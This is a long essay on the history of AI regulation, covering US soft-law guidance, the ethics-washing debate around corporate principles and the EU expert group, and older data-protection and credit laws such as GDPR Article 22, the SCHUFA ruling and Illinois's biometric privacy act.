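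AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* warned that pressure for "tougher" regulation was inevitable and that rules which stifled innovation would be counterproductive, but it did not oppose all hard law. Its main evidence came from a study of privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, where the rules were strict and detailed, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined broader goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there hired privacy staff and adapted their practices. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but it supports a broad law that is enforced.

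### Trump's order and the 2020 guidance

The Trump administration kept Obama's approach and stated it more bluntly. Thierer thinks this was one of the few subjects on which the two presidents largely agreed. He quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology officer, who told a conference in Lisbon in 2019 that the United States did not need "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations".

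On 11 February 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed agencies to make AI research a priority, open up government data and reduce barriers to the use of AI. He gave the budget office 180 days to write guidance for regulators. The office released a draft in January 2020 and the final version on 17 November 2020, 21 months after the order.

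In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), Russell Vought, the director of the budget office, told agencies to avoid anything that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He rejected a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard", and asked agencies to compare each system with whatever it would replace. If an AI application lowered a risk, the rules should presumably permit it. This is sensible, within limits. A driverless car that kills fewer people than human drivers do is an improvement, even if it still kills some.

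Vought did accept narrow rules for specific risks if evidence supported them. He preferred performance standards to rules about a system's design, which would soon be out of date. But agencies were to regulate only after deciding that federal rules were necessary. Otherwise they could issue voluntary guidance or run pilot programmes that exempted companies from existing rules. They could also sometimes use their powers against burdensome state laws.

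The guidance had an effect even as a draft. Within days of its release, Peter Feldman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission quoted its warning against precaution in a letter to the commission's acting chairman (Feldman 2020). Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* judged the final version reasoned and nuanced but found real causes for concern about its long-term effect on regulation.

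The demand for evidence is a concern because companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail, and an agency that has to show a specific risk before it can regulate needs some way to get it. Vought suggested that agencies collect data through the pilot programmes, but these would cover only the companies that took part. The guidance also applied only to narrow AI and gave regulators no advice about general AI, though in 2016 the White House had at least asked officials to watch for signs of it.

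Officials who thought regulation was too slow for AI took almost two years to tell agencies to be careful about regulating it. Agencies then had another 180 days to submit their plans. *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* pointed out that this pushed the work into the next administration.

### Guidance instead of rules for driverless cars

In 2016 the Department of Transportation faced two new kinds of vehicle and wrote binding rules for only one of them, small commercial drones. These rules, issued by its aviation agency, took effect on 29 August. Drones had to weigh less than 55 pounds, fly by day at 400 feet or lower, and stay within sight of a licensed operator. They could not fly over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it gathered safety data.

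The department released the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy for driverless cars on 20 September. The policy gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment as guidance, offered the states a model policy, and explained how the highway-safety agency could use its existing powers. The agency could exempt unusual designs from some standards, recall unsafe vehicles, and reinterpret old rules. AI100 notes that the agency had already decided that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" of a car.

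Drones and driverless cars started from different legal positions. Companies needed the aviation agency's permission to fly drones commercially, so drones could not operate in large numbers without a new rule. A driverless car that met the ordinary safety standards needed no advance federal approval, so its makers could manage without one. In Thierer's terms, drones were born in captivity and driverless cars were born mostly free. A preference for light regulation therefore produced hard law for drones and soft law for driverless cars.

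According to Thierer, the department under Obama "flirted" with requiring approval before sale but took no formal action. Under Trump it issued new guidance in numbered versions, reaching version 4.0 in January 2020. Thierer thinks these documents read more like friendly advice to developers than restrictions.

Regulators had a good technical reason not to require approval for driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have needed to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. No company could have done this before putting large numbers of cars on the road. A strict approval rule might have kept driverless cars off the road for years, including any that were safer than human drivers.

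This does not explain why the department left reporting voluntary. The White House officials had observed that airlines shared data on accidents and near misses, while the car industry had no comparable system. Only fatal accidents were consistently reported, which made it harder to tell whether an automated car was safe. The officials recommended that the department work with industry to share more data. The department could have tried to require reports of every crash and serious near miss involving an automated car without first deciding how safe the cars had to be. Those reports would have supplied the evidence that a later safety standard needed.

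### The argument in 2026

Some writers still argue against regulating AI. In *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, Nick Gillespie argues that consumers will be the ones to suffer from current federal controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. He recalls that technology executives came to accept regulation in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that year that a large company like his had the resources to comply with new rules, but a smaller one just starting out might struggle.

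An expensive approval system in 2017 could have protected Google and Facebook from new competitors. OpenAI, then less than two years old, might have been among the companies that suffered. This is probably the strongest argument for having waited, because it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

The best reply is that the burden depends on what a rule requires and who has to follow it. Tutt's trials could have ruined a small company, while Altman's capability demonstrations would have applied only to groups working on the most advanced systems. Waiting also gives large companies time to grow before anyone writes rules, so it does not stop them from shaping those rules. Facebook was 14 years old and had more than two billion users when Zuckerberg told Congress he was ready to work with it on reform.

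## The case that companies replaced law with voluntary ethics

In May 2018, a month after Zuckerberg told Congress that he was ready to work on reform, Facebook announced a commitment to ethical AI and a tool for finding bias. Microsoft had published ethical principles for AI that January, and Google and IBM released their own guidelines and tools by the end of September. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at MIT's Media Lab, sets these announcements beside the year's scandals, which included the leak of more than 50 million Facebook users' data to a political marketing firm and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police departments. Critics such as Ochigame think the companies made these announcements when they did because they saw binding rules coming and wanted to offer voluntary ethics instead.

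If they are right, governments that relied on soft law while they studied AI were relying on promises meant to keep them waiting.

### What would show ethics washing

Ethics washing is the critics' term for using ethical principles or boards to avoid or delay binding rules. Wagner made an early version of the charge in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz, defined the term in slides for a European Parliament seminar as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace policy-making or regulation. This definition depends on motive, so it does not cover a company that publishes sincere but useless principles.

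Companies' motives are hard to prove. The best evidence would be internal messages in which executives describe ethics work as a way to prevent a law. Evidence that companies promoted principles while lobbying against bills, or used their seats on an ethics panel to remove anything that resembled a ban, would also count. To show that the tactic worked, a critic would have to identify a rule that would have come sooner, or been stricter, without it. Timing proves little by itself, because the scandals that made legislators want rules also gave employees and customers reasons to demand principles.

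### How the principles spread

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and universities and nonprofits joined them. The partnership describes itself as a "multistakeholder body" and denies that it lobbies. In April 2018, its executive director told a House of Representatives committee that it was a resource for policymakers and did research on good practice and the social effects of AI.

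Google adopted its AI principles in June 2018, after its employees rebelled over a military contract and forced the company to retreat, according to *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019). The principles included a pledge not to design AI for weapons. The pressure came from Google's own staff, which fits poorly with the idea that companies wrote principles only to forestall legislators.

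On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to help it apply the principles. Kent Walker, a senior executive, said that the council could not veto projects but that its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Employees petitioned for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on 30 March. Google abolished the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* recounts. The council's design is better evidence for the critics than its embarrassingly quick collapse, because even a lasting council could only have given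 advice that Google was free to ignore.

By then such principles were common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, tried to collect all of them. They started from four web pages that listed guidelines, ran six search phrases through Google, followed references in the documents they found, and watched for new releases until 23 April 2019. They found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and recorded by hand which principles each one contained.

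No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). However, issuers disagreed about what the principles meant and how to put them into practice, and it remained unclear who should enforce them or which should take priority when they conflicted. Data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits as a way to make AI transparent, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. Companies wrote much less about discrimination, which many laws forbid, than about fairness and bias.

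These preferences fit the charge, because a company can apply a technical fix by itself, while an audit gives outsiders access. But the number of documents is poor evidence that companies had taken over the debate. Companies and their alliances issued 23, while government agencies and intergovernmental bodies issued 26. The collection also includes the European Parliament's 2017 report on robotics, which asked for binding law. The search covered only five European languages, so it missed any guidelines available only in other languages, such as Chinese.

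### The European expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write non-binding ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment, which could include new laws. Metzinger, a member, divides the 52 experts in his slides into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta include lobby groups and count 26 from industry, half the group. They count only four experts in ethics.

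Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the group was too dominated by industry. The group had no academic expert on data protection, but the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by an employee, by the lobby group Digitaleurope, and by the chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

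All four appeared in the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released for comment on 18 December. But the group's members called them "critical concerns" and noted that they had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns. This wording already fell well short of a ban. For scoring within a single field, such as education, the members asked for a transparent procedure and ideally a way to opt out. The final version of 8 April 2019 no longer contained the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the industry members. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

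Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives a more favourable account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have written a dissent, but all 52 signed without one. The final text still treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, the developer should not proceed with the system in that form. This does constrain developers, but it lets them decide when the constraint applies. A list of forbidden uses would have taken that decision away from a company that wanted to sell facial recognition.

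The deletion of the red lines is the best European evidence for ethics washing, because industry members apparently used their seats on an ethics panel to remove prohibitions. But this account comes largely from two panel members who argued against the deletion and lost.

The removal of the passage on long-term risks is much weaker evidence. In the December draft, the members mentioned conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. They called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but potentially very harmful, and suggested investing in ways to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote, they warned that self-improving AI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The final version had only a footnote, which recorded that some members took such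 risks seriously and "many others consider this unrealistic".

This passage probably disappeared because the experts really disagreed. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics threatened to withdraw over it, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi had also accepted a seat on Google's council, which critics may find telling, but scepticism about superintelligence was common among researchers, as the White House had learned in 2016. Smuha writes that the group argued about general AI until the last hour of its last meeting, and that members often did not split by type of organisation on the most controversial points.

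### Metzinger's two judgments

Metzinger took his complaint to the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel the same month. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and described talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time", as quoted in Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on text that the group rejected. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported Metzinger's call for universities to take the debate out of the industry's hands.

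In the same article, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject". He thought the United States and China had nothing comparable, so the guidelines could be the best available without being good. He considered their basis in European fundamental rights excellent and their abstract principles at least acceptable, but he objected that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

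He also wanted binding, enforceable rules, which raises the question of whether the guidelines delayed a law. Klöver and Fanta found that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time, a delay that suited Digitaleurope. But the group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, only about a month after the date planned in the draft. Smuha reports that in them the members called on the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory audits and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, still found the recommendations deficient, partly because they neglected the power that comes from controlling digital infrastructure.

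Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. In February 2020, within a year of the guidelines, the Commission published a white paper with plans for binding rules, and the proposed law followed fourteen months later. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, were disappointed by the white paper. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they complained that the Commission had ignored its experts and treated the ethicists as a "fig leaf". They most liked the plan to check AI systems before companies could sell them, but objected that it covered only high-risk sectors.

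The ethics exercise probably delayed regulation in Europe by a year at most, the time between the group's creation and its recommendations on law. The Commission bears much of the responsibility for that year. Smuha points out that it had ordered the group to write non-binding guidelines, and that expert groups cannot make law in any case. Metzinger himself told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes used ethics as a substitute for regulation.

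### Ochigame and the money behind the research

Ochigame makes a similar charge about universities. For 14 months Ochigame worked in the Media Lab group of Joi Ito, who had interviewed Obama for Wired, and left in August 2019 after Ito admitted taking money from the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. From 2017 Ito had financed research through a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance, based at MIT and Harvard. Most of the money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The fund's first director had previously led Google's public policy work on AI. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept.)

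According to Ochigame, companies could accept voluntary principles, or a moderate law that required technical adjustments without hurting profits much, but they resisted laws that restricted or banned a technology. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame argues that research on "fair" algorithms served this agenda by suggesting that a controversial system needed adjusting when perhaps nobody should use it. Ochigame's version of the charge is harder to refute than Metzinger's, because the eventual passage of a law does not disprove it.

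Ochigame's main example concerns a California Senate bill to abolish cash bail and expand the use of software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such scores at all, but the partnership's draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After criticism, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

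Ochigame's group urged Ito to leave the partnership. The Media Lab stayed, although Ito wrote to a hedge-fund billionaire that the partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort.

Critics rarely get evidence this close to the people involved, but it does not show a plan. Ito also wrote that Suleyman had meant the partnership to be much more substantive and that it was "taking the trajectory that these things take". The bail case doesn't reveal an obvious commercial motive either, since none of the partnership's major companies sold software for pretrial decisions. Ochigame thinks this made it easy for them to make concessions. The staff may also have sincerely believed the scores could be improved.

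Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. The partnership's earlier statement to Congress, that it existed to inform policymakers, comes closest to a defence from the companies' side. Other critics of the industry welcomed the article. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested a harsher headline, with "buys academia" instead of "manipulates", and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the piece among other critical essays on AI ethics.

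A better defence is that the funders did not dictate the findings. Ochigame's group worked at one of the two institutions behind the fund and still rejected risk scores outright, and Ochigame grants that some research in the field is "useful and nuanced". But funders can influence which questions researchers ask. Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because they wanted to offer an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". Their motive was self-interested, but it reflected an expectation that regulators would act.

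### What became law and what lapsed

Defenders of the principles see them as preparation for law. Their best example is the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019. All 36 members and six other countries signed up. In June the G20 countries, including China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's. Smuha notes that several experts from the Commission's group also advised the OECD, which took up the group's idea of "trustworthy AI". She also thought the OECD principles were relatively abstract and was unsure how countries would carry them out.

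Later law has much in common with the voluntary guidelines. The Commission's guidelines asked for human oversight, technical robustness, good data governance and transparency, and the EU's AI Act made all of these compulsory for high-risk systems. The act's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's. The act also addresses most of the deleted red lines. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines. Its preamble mentions the risk of losing control of the most capable general-purpose models. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because the act does not apply to military systems. The guidelines also asked for care for the environment, which the act leaves mainly to voluntary codes.

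Lawmakers might have reached the same rules without the principles, since data protection and product safety law already contained similar duties. Still, the experts who wrote the guidelines had spent nine months turning vague words into requirements that a developer could check, which must have saved the law's drafters some work. The guidelines hardly look like a successful attempt to prevent regulation, since so much of their content became compulsory five years later.

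Google's promise about weapons never became law, and it lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company published new principles that dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had covered weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Because Google withdrew the promise openly, a consumer-protection agency would struggle to treat the change as a broken promise.

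## The case that existing law already covered AI

Google could drop its pledge on weapons because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Some lawyers think arguments over such pledges drew attention away from laws that already covered AI and that courts and regulators could enforce. Software that scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or recognises faces has to process information about people, and legislators have regulated such processing since 1970.

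Rotenberg makes the historical part of the argument in Communications of the ACM, where he writes that many elements of effective governance were "already well known" before generative AI became widespread in 2022. He includes impact assessments, supervisory authorities and a clear division of duties between a system's builders and its users. He also thinks a definition of AI should include older programs that follow hand-written rules, because the field began with them. Under that definition, a 1978 law on computerised decisions was already an AI law. But Rotenberg still wants governments to move quickly, and he does not claim that the old laws are enough. He says AI policy was an esoteric topic less than a decade ago.

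Djeffal (2020) makes the legal part of the argument in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, which recommends responding to a new technology by carefully working out what existing law can do, rather than immediately calling for new rules or opposing them. The paper's example is a European rule against leaving important decisions entirely to computers, which began in France in 1978 and still applies. The rule is a good test because it deals directly with automated judgment and has a record of more than forty years.

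### France's 1978 law

The French law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a database in which the government planned to link all its records on each citizen through a single identifier. A news report had revealed the plan. Hesse's pioneering 1970 law had not mentioned automated decisions. The French government's 1976 draft included a rule on them, but it applied only to courts and public offices until parliament extended it to private companies.

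The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricted judges more than everyone else. If a court decision involved assessing someone's behaviour, the judge could not base it on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. Public offices and companies could use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision. One article set both rules and contained no exceptions. The next article gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

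Companies also had to declare their automated processing of personal data to a new national commission before they started. Anyone who didn't risked six months to three years in prison. But the commission had to issue a receipt without delay, and the company could then go ahead without needing its approval.

The pacing problem did not apply to the French law, which was decades ahead of the technology. Fully automated decisions were still a distant prospect in France, but according to Djeffal, a parliamentary report cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Almost forty years later, White House officials were worrying about software that helped American judges predict reoffending. A French judge could not lawfully have relied on such software.

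### Article 15 and a refused loan

The European Union adopted a weaker version in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to give people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. According to Bygrave (2000) in *Minding the machine*, the right applied only if four conditions held: a decision had been made, it had legal or other significant effects on the person, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing was meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

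There were two main exceptions. A computer could decide alone about a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if the company had suitable safeguards, such as a way for the person to put their point of view. It could also decide alone if a law authorised this and protected the person's interests.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan in 1999. The bank's computer looks up her credit score and rejects her, and no employee sees the application. All four conditions hold, so the bank needs safeguards. The European Commission had discussed this situation in 1992, while the directive was still a draft. It thought a bank could approve loans on a score alone, but that after a bad score the bank should, for example, delay its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

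Suppose an employee looks at the score and confirms the refusal. Bygrave thought the decision would still count as automated if nobody had actively assessed the result. But the bank could say its employee had considered the application, and the woman would find it very hard to prove otherwise. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment in practice and so appears to escape the rule. The Commission had warned in 1992 that people might give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer, yet the final text applied only when no human was really involved.

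Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it applied only if every condition was met. Even if an objection succeeded, the bank only had to review its criteria and could then keep them. Governments also disagreed about what kind of rule it was. Belgium banned the decisions outright, while Sweden let people opt out of them.

People hardly ever used Article 15. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes it as little noticed, even by lawyers, and "scarcely ever litigated". Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, found only a handful of decisions. In 1998 France's Court of Cassation held that the article did not cover a computerised comparison of a physiotherapist's bills with those of colleagues. Twenty years later, Italy's regulator fined a car-sharing company €60,000 for setting personalised prices by algorithm. France's regulator had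 by then ordered universities to involve people meaningfully in an automated admissions system.

A German woman went to court to find out how a credit score worked. Her car finance had at first fallen through because SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had supplied incorrect information, according to a background note from LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2014), a state data protection office. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed her claim in January 2014. It said that credit scoring was an automated decision only if the lender relied on the score without examining the case any further, so a score that merely informed a human's decision did not qualify.

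### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) carried the rule over as Article 22 but dropped the requirement that the computer be evaluating someone's personality. It added explicit consent as a third exception, alongside contracts and legal authorisation. If a company relies on consent or a contract, people can state their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The regulation also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions. Regulators can now fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

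Enforcement increased, and by April 2022 Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna could draw on 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidance documents from regulators. In 2019, for example, Finland's regulator objected to a lender that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age, pointing out that age does not show whether a person can pay.

Some of the toughest decisions did not depend on Article 22. A court in Marseille annulled plans for facial recognition at the gates of two schools because the pupils could not freely consent and badges would have been enough. Hungary's regulator fined a bank more than €650,000 for using AI to detect emotion in customers' voices. It did not pursue Article 22, because it concluded that the system made no direct decisions, but it found that the bank had broken several other parts of the GDPR. These decisions are the best evidence that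 existing law covered AI. They applied ordinary duties to have a legal basis for using data, to use no more than necessary and to tell people about it, even where Article 22 did not apply.

Regulators sometimes disagreed about what those duties meant. Spain fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using facial recognition to keep out two convicted robbers. Denmark allowed a football club to use the technology against about 50 banned fans, with conditions on storage, signs and encryption.

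The rule's most important test, the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), came from another refused loan. A lender had turned down the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase data that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score, 85.96% according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, and outlined its method. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or their weights, calling these trade secrets. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

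This left her with no one who could explain the refusal. The lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did, denied having made any decision. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden judges put the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023 that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden judges had found that a bad score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA could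 still rely on an exception if German law provided a valid one, which the Court left to the German judges to decide.

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. In CJEU (2025), an Austrian case, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of which data an agency used and how. The Wiesbaden judges ruled in December 2025, more than seven years after OQ complained. They found SCHUFA's explanation inadequate and ordered the commissioner to act, IHK Saarland reports.

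The limits of this right are still unclear. Austria's highest administrative court held in VwGH (2026) that people can demand this kind of explanation only if an automated decision has actually affected them. Germany planned to introduce a new statute on scoring in November 2026, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv).

European law therefore protected people against loan refusals by computer long before anyone talked about regulating AI, but 31 years passed between the Commission giving a bad credit score as an example and the EU's highest court applying the rule to one. The core of the text barely changed in that time. No regulator or court had been willing to apply it to the way lenders worked, and a new AI statute in 2017 could easily have had the same problem.

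### American laws of the 1970s

The United States started earlier than France but took a different approach. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. These companies must use reasonable procedures to make the reports accurate, leave out most old negative information and investigate when someone disputes an entry. A lender that rejects an applicant because of a report must tell the applicant and name the company that supplied it.

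An American in OQ's position would have had no right to a human decision, but a better chance of learning why the lender refused her. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to entitle rejected applicants to specific reasons. Under the federal regulation that implements it, a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. For this one purpose, American law was arguably more useful than Article 15, because it specified exactly what lenders had to do and applied whether or not a human had been involved.

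Regulators have also applied the 1970 credit reporting law to new businesses. In 2012 the website Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had sold online profiles to employers for screening job applicants without following the law. But the law does not apply to most other uses of personal data, however complex the software.

In 1973 a federal committee proposed a much broader "Code of Fair Information Practice" in its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had set up the committee to study computerised records, and Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, chaired it. The code would ban secret systems of personal records. It would let people find out what a record said and how an organisation used it, correct the record, and stop the organisation from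 using it for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations would have to make sure the data were reliable enough for the intended use.

The committee wanted Congress to apply this code to all automated systems of personal data, in business as well as government. Courts would have enforced it through penalties and lawsuits. The committee did not want a new agency to license the systems, because it thought licensing would be complicated and expensive. If Congress had agreed, the United States would have had a general law on computerised personal data more than twenty years before the EU's directive.

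Senator Sam Ervin's first version of the Privacy Act would have covered private companies, but the act that President Gerald Ford signed on 31 December 1974 covered only federal agencies and contractors that ran record systems for them. Most companies could still use personal data as they liked unless a narrower law, such as the one on credit reports, stopped them.

The closest American equivalent to the French rule came in 1988, when Congress amended the Privacy Act to deal with computer matching. Agencies had begun comparing databases to find people claiming benefits improperly. The amendment generally requires an agency that finds a match to verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply before cutting off a benefit. This is a sensible protection against automated error, but it does not cover people turned away by a private company's software.

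### What states and cities passed

States and cities filled some of the remaining gaps, with very uneven results. Their most effective law was probably the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and people feared it would sell their prints. Illinois therefore required private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans, and banned them from selling this data. Government agencies and many financial institutions were exempt.

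The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act gave people a reason to sue by offering $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that they did not have to prove any injury beyond the violation itself. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the act over its scanning of users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the feature and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Google agreed to pay $100 million over a similar feature. Clearview AI, which had built a face-search tool from billions of online photographs, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide.

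A fingerprint law thus changed how some of the largest AI companies used facial recognition, and did so without an AI regulator. It also exposed companies to alarmingly large damages. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle, a burger chain whose workers scanned their fingers to use company computers, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that each person could generally recover only once from the same company for the same practice.

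New York City had much less success finding out about its own software. In 2017, City Council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of programs they used to police people, penalise them or allocate services. After objections about security and companies' trade secrets, the council settled for a task force, and the bill creating it became law in January 2018. The task force was supposed to recommend how the city should explain automated decisions and deal with any harm those decisions caused.

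The law gave the task force no power to demand information, and agencies did not have to reveal anything proprietary or sensitive. Members spent a lot of time arguing with officials over which software counted as an automated decision system. In April 2019 some of them complained to the council that the city still had not told them about the specific systems it used. The final report, that November, recommended better procedures in general terms but did not list the systems. The task force could not examine the systems it was supposed to study, which is a problem for the view that governments only needed to study AI before regulating it. A 2022 city law required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

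California's law on bots, also from 2018, prohibits people from using an automated online account to intentionally deceive someone in California about whether it is human, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. An early version would have made social media companies investigate reported bots and label or remove them, but legislators dropped this, and the final law puts no duty on the platforms. It does not expressly let individuals sue, and it seems to have led to hardly any cases. The law would not have covered a chatbot that deceived people for some other reason, such as to keep them talking.

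San Francisco went furthest in restricting a technology. In May 2019 its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Departments also needed the board's approval for other surveillance equipment. The ban did not apply to private businesses or to federal agencies, such as those that run airport security.

The ordinance was a little too broad. City employees had iPhones that unlocked by recognising their owners' faces, so the board had to amend it within months. Police could also evade the ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times, apparently without finding a match. Still, the city had prohibited its police from using a form of AI before the practice became routine, which is about as early as regulation can reasonably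 come.

### Did any of these laws reach the models themselves?

All these laws deal with what people do with a system or with the data that go into it. Bygrave distinguishes between building a profile and applying it to someone. Article 15, the rule on automated decisions, directly restricted only the second step. In 1990 the Commission had proposed banning telephone companies from building electronic profiles of their subscribers, but it deleted the ban from later drafts. Training an AI model corresponds roughly to building a profile, which Article 15 did not directly restrict.

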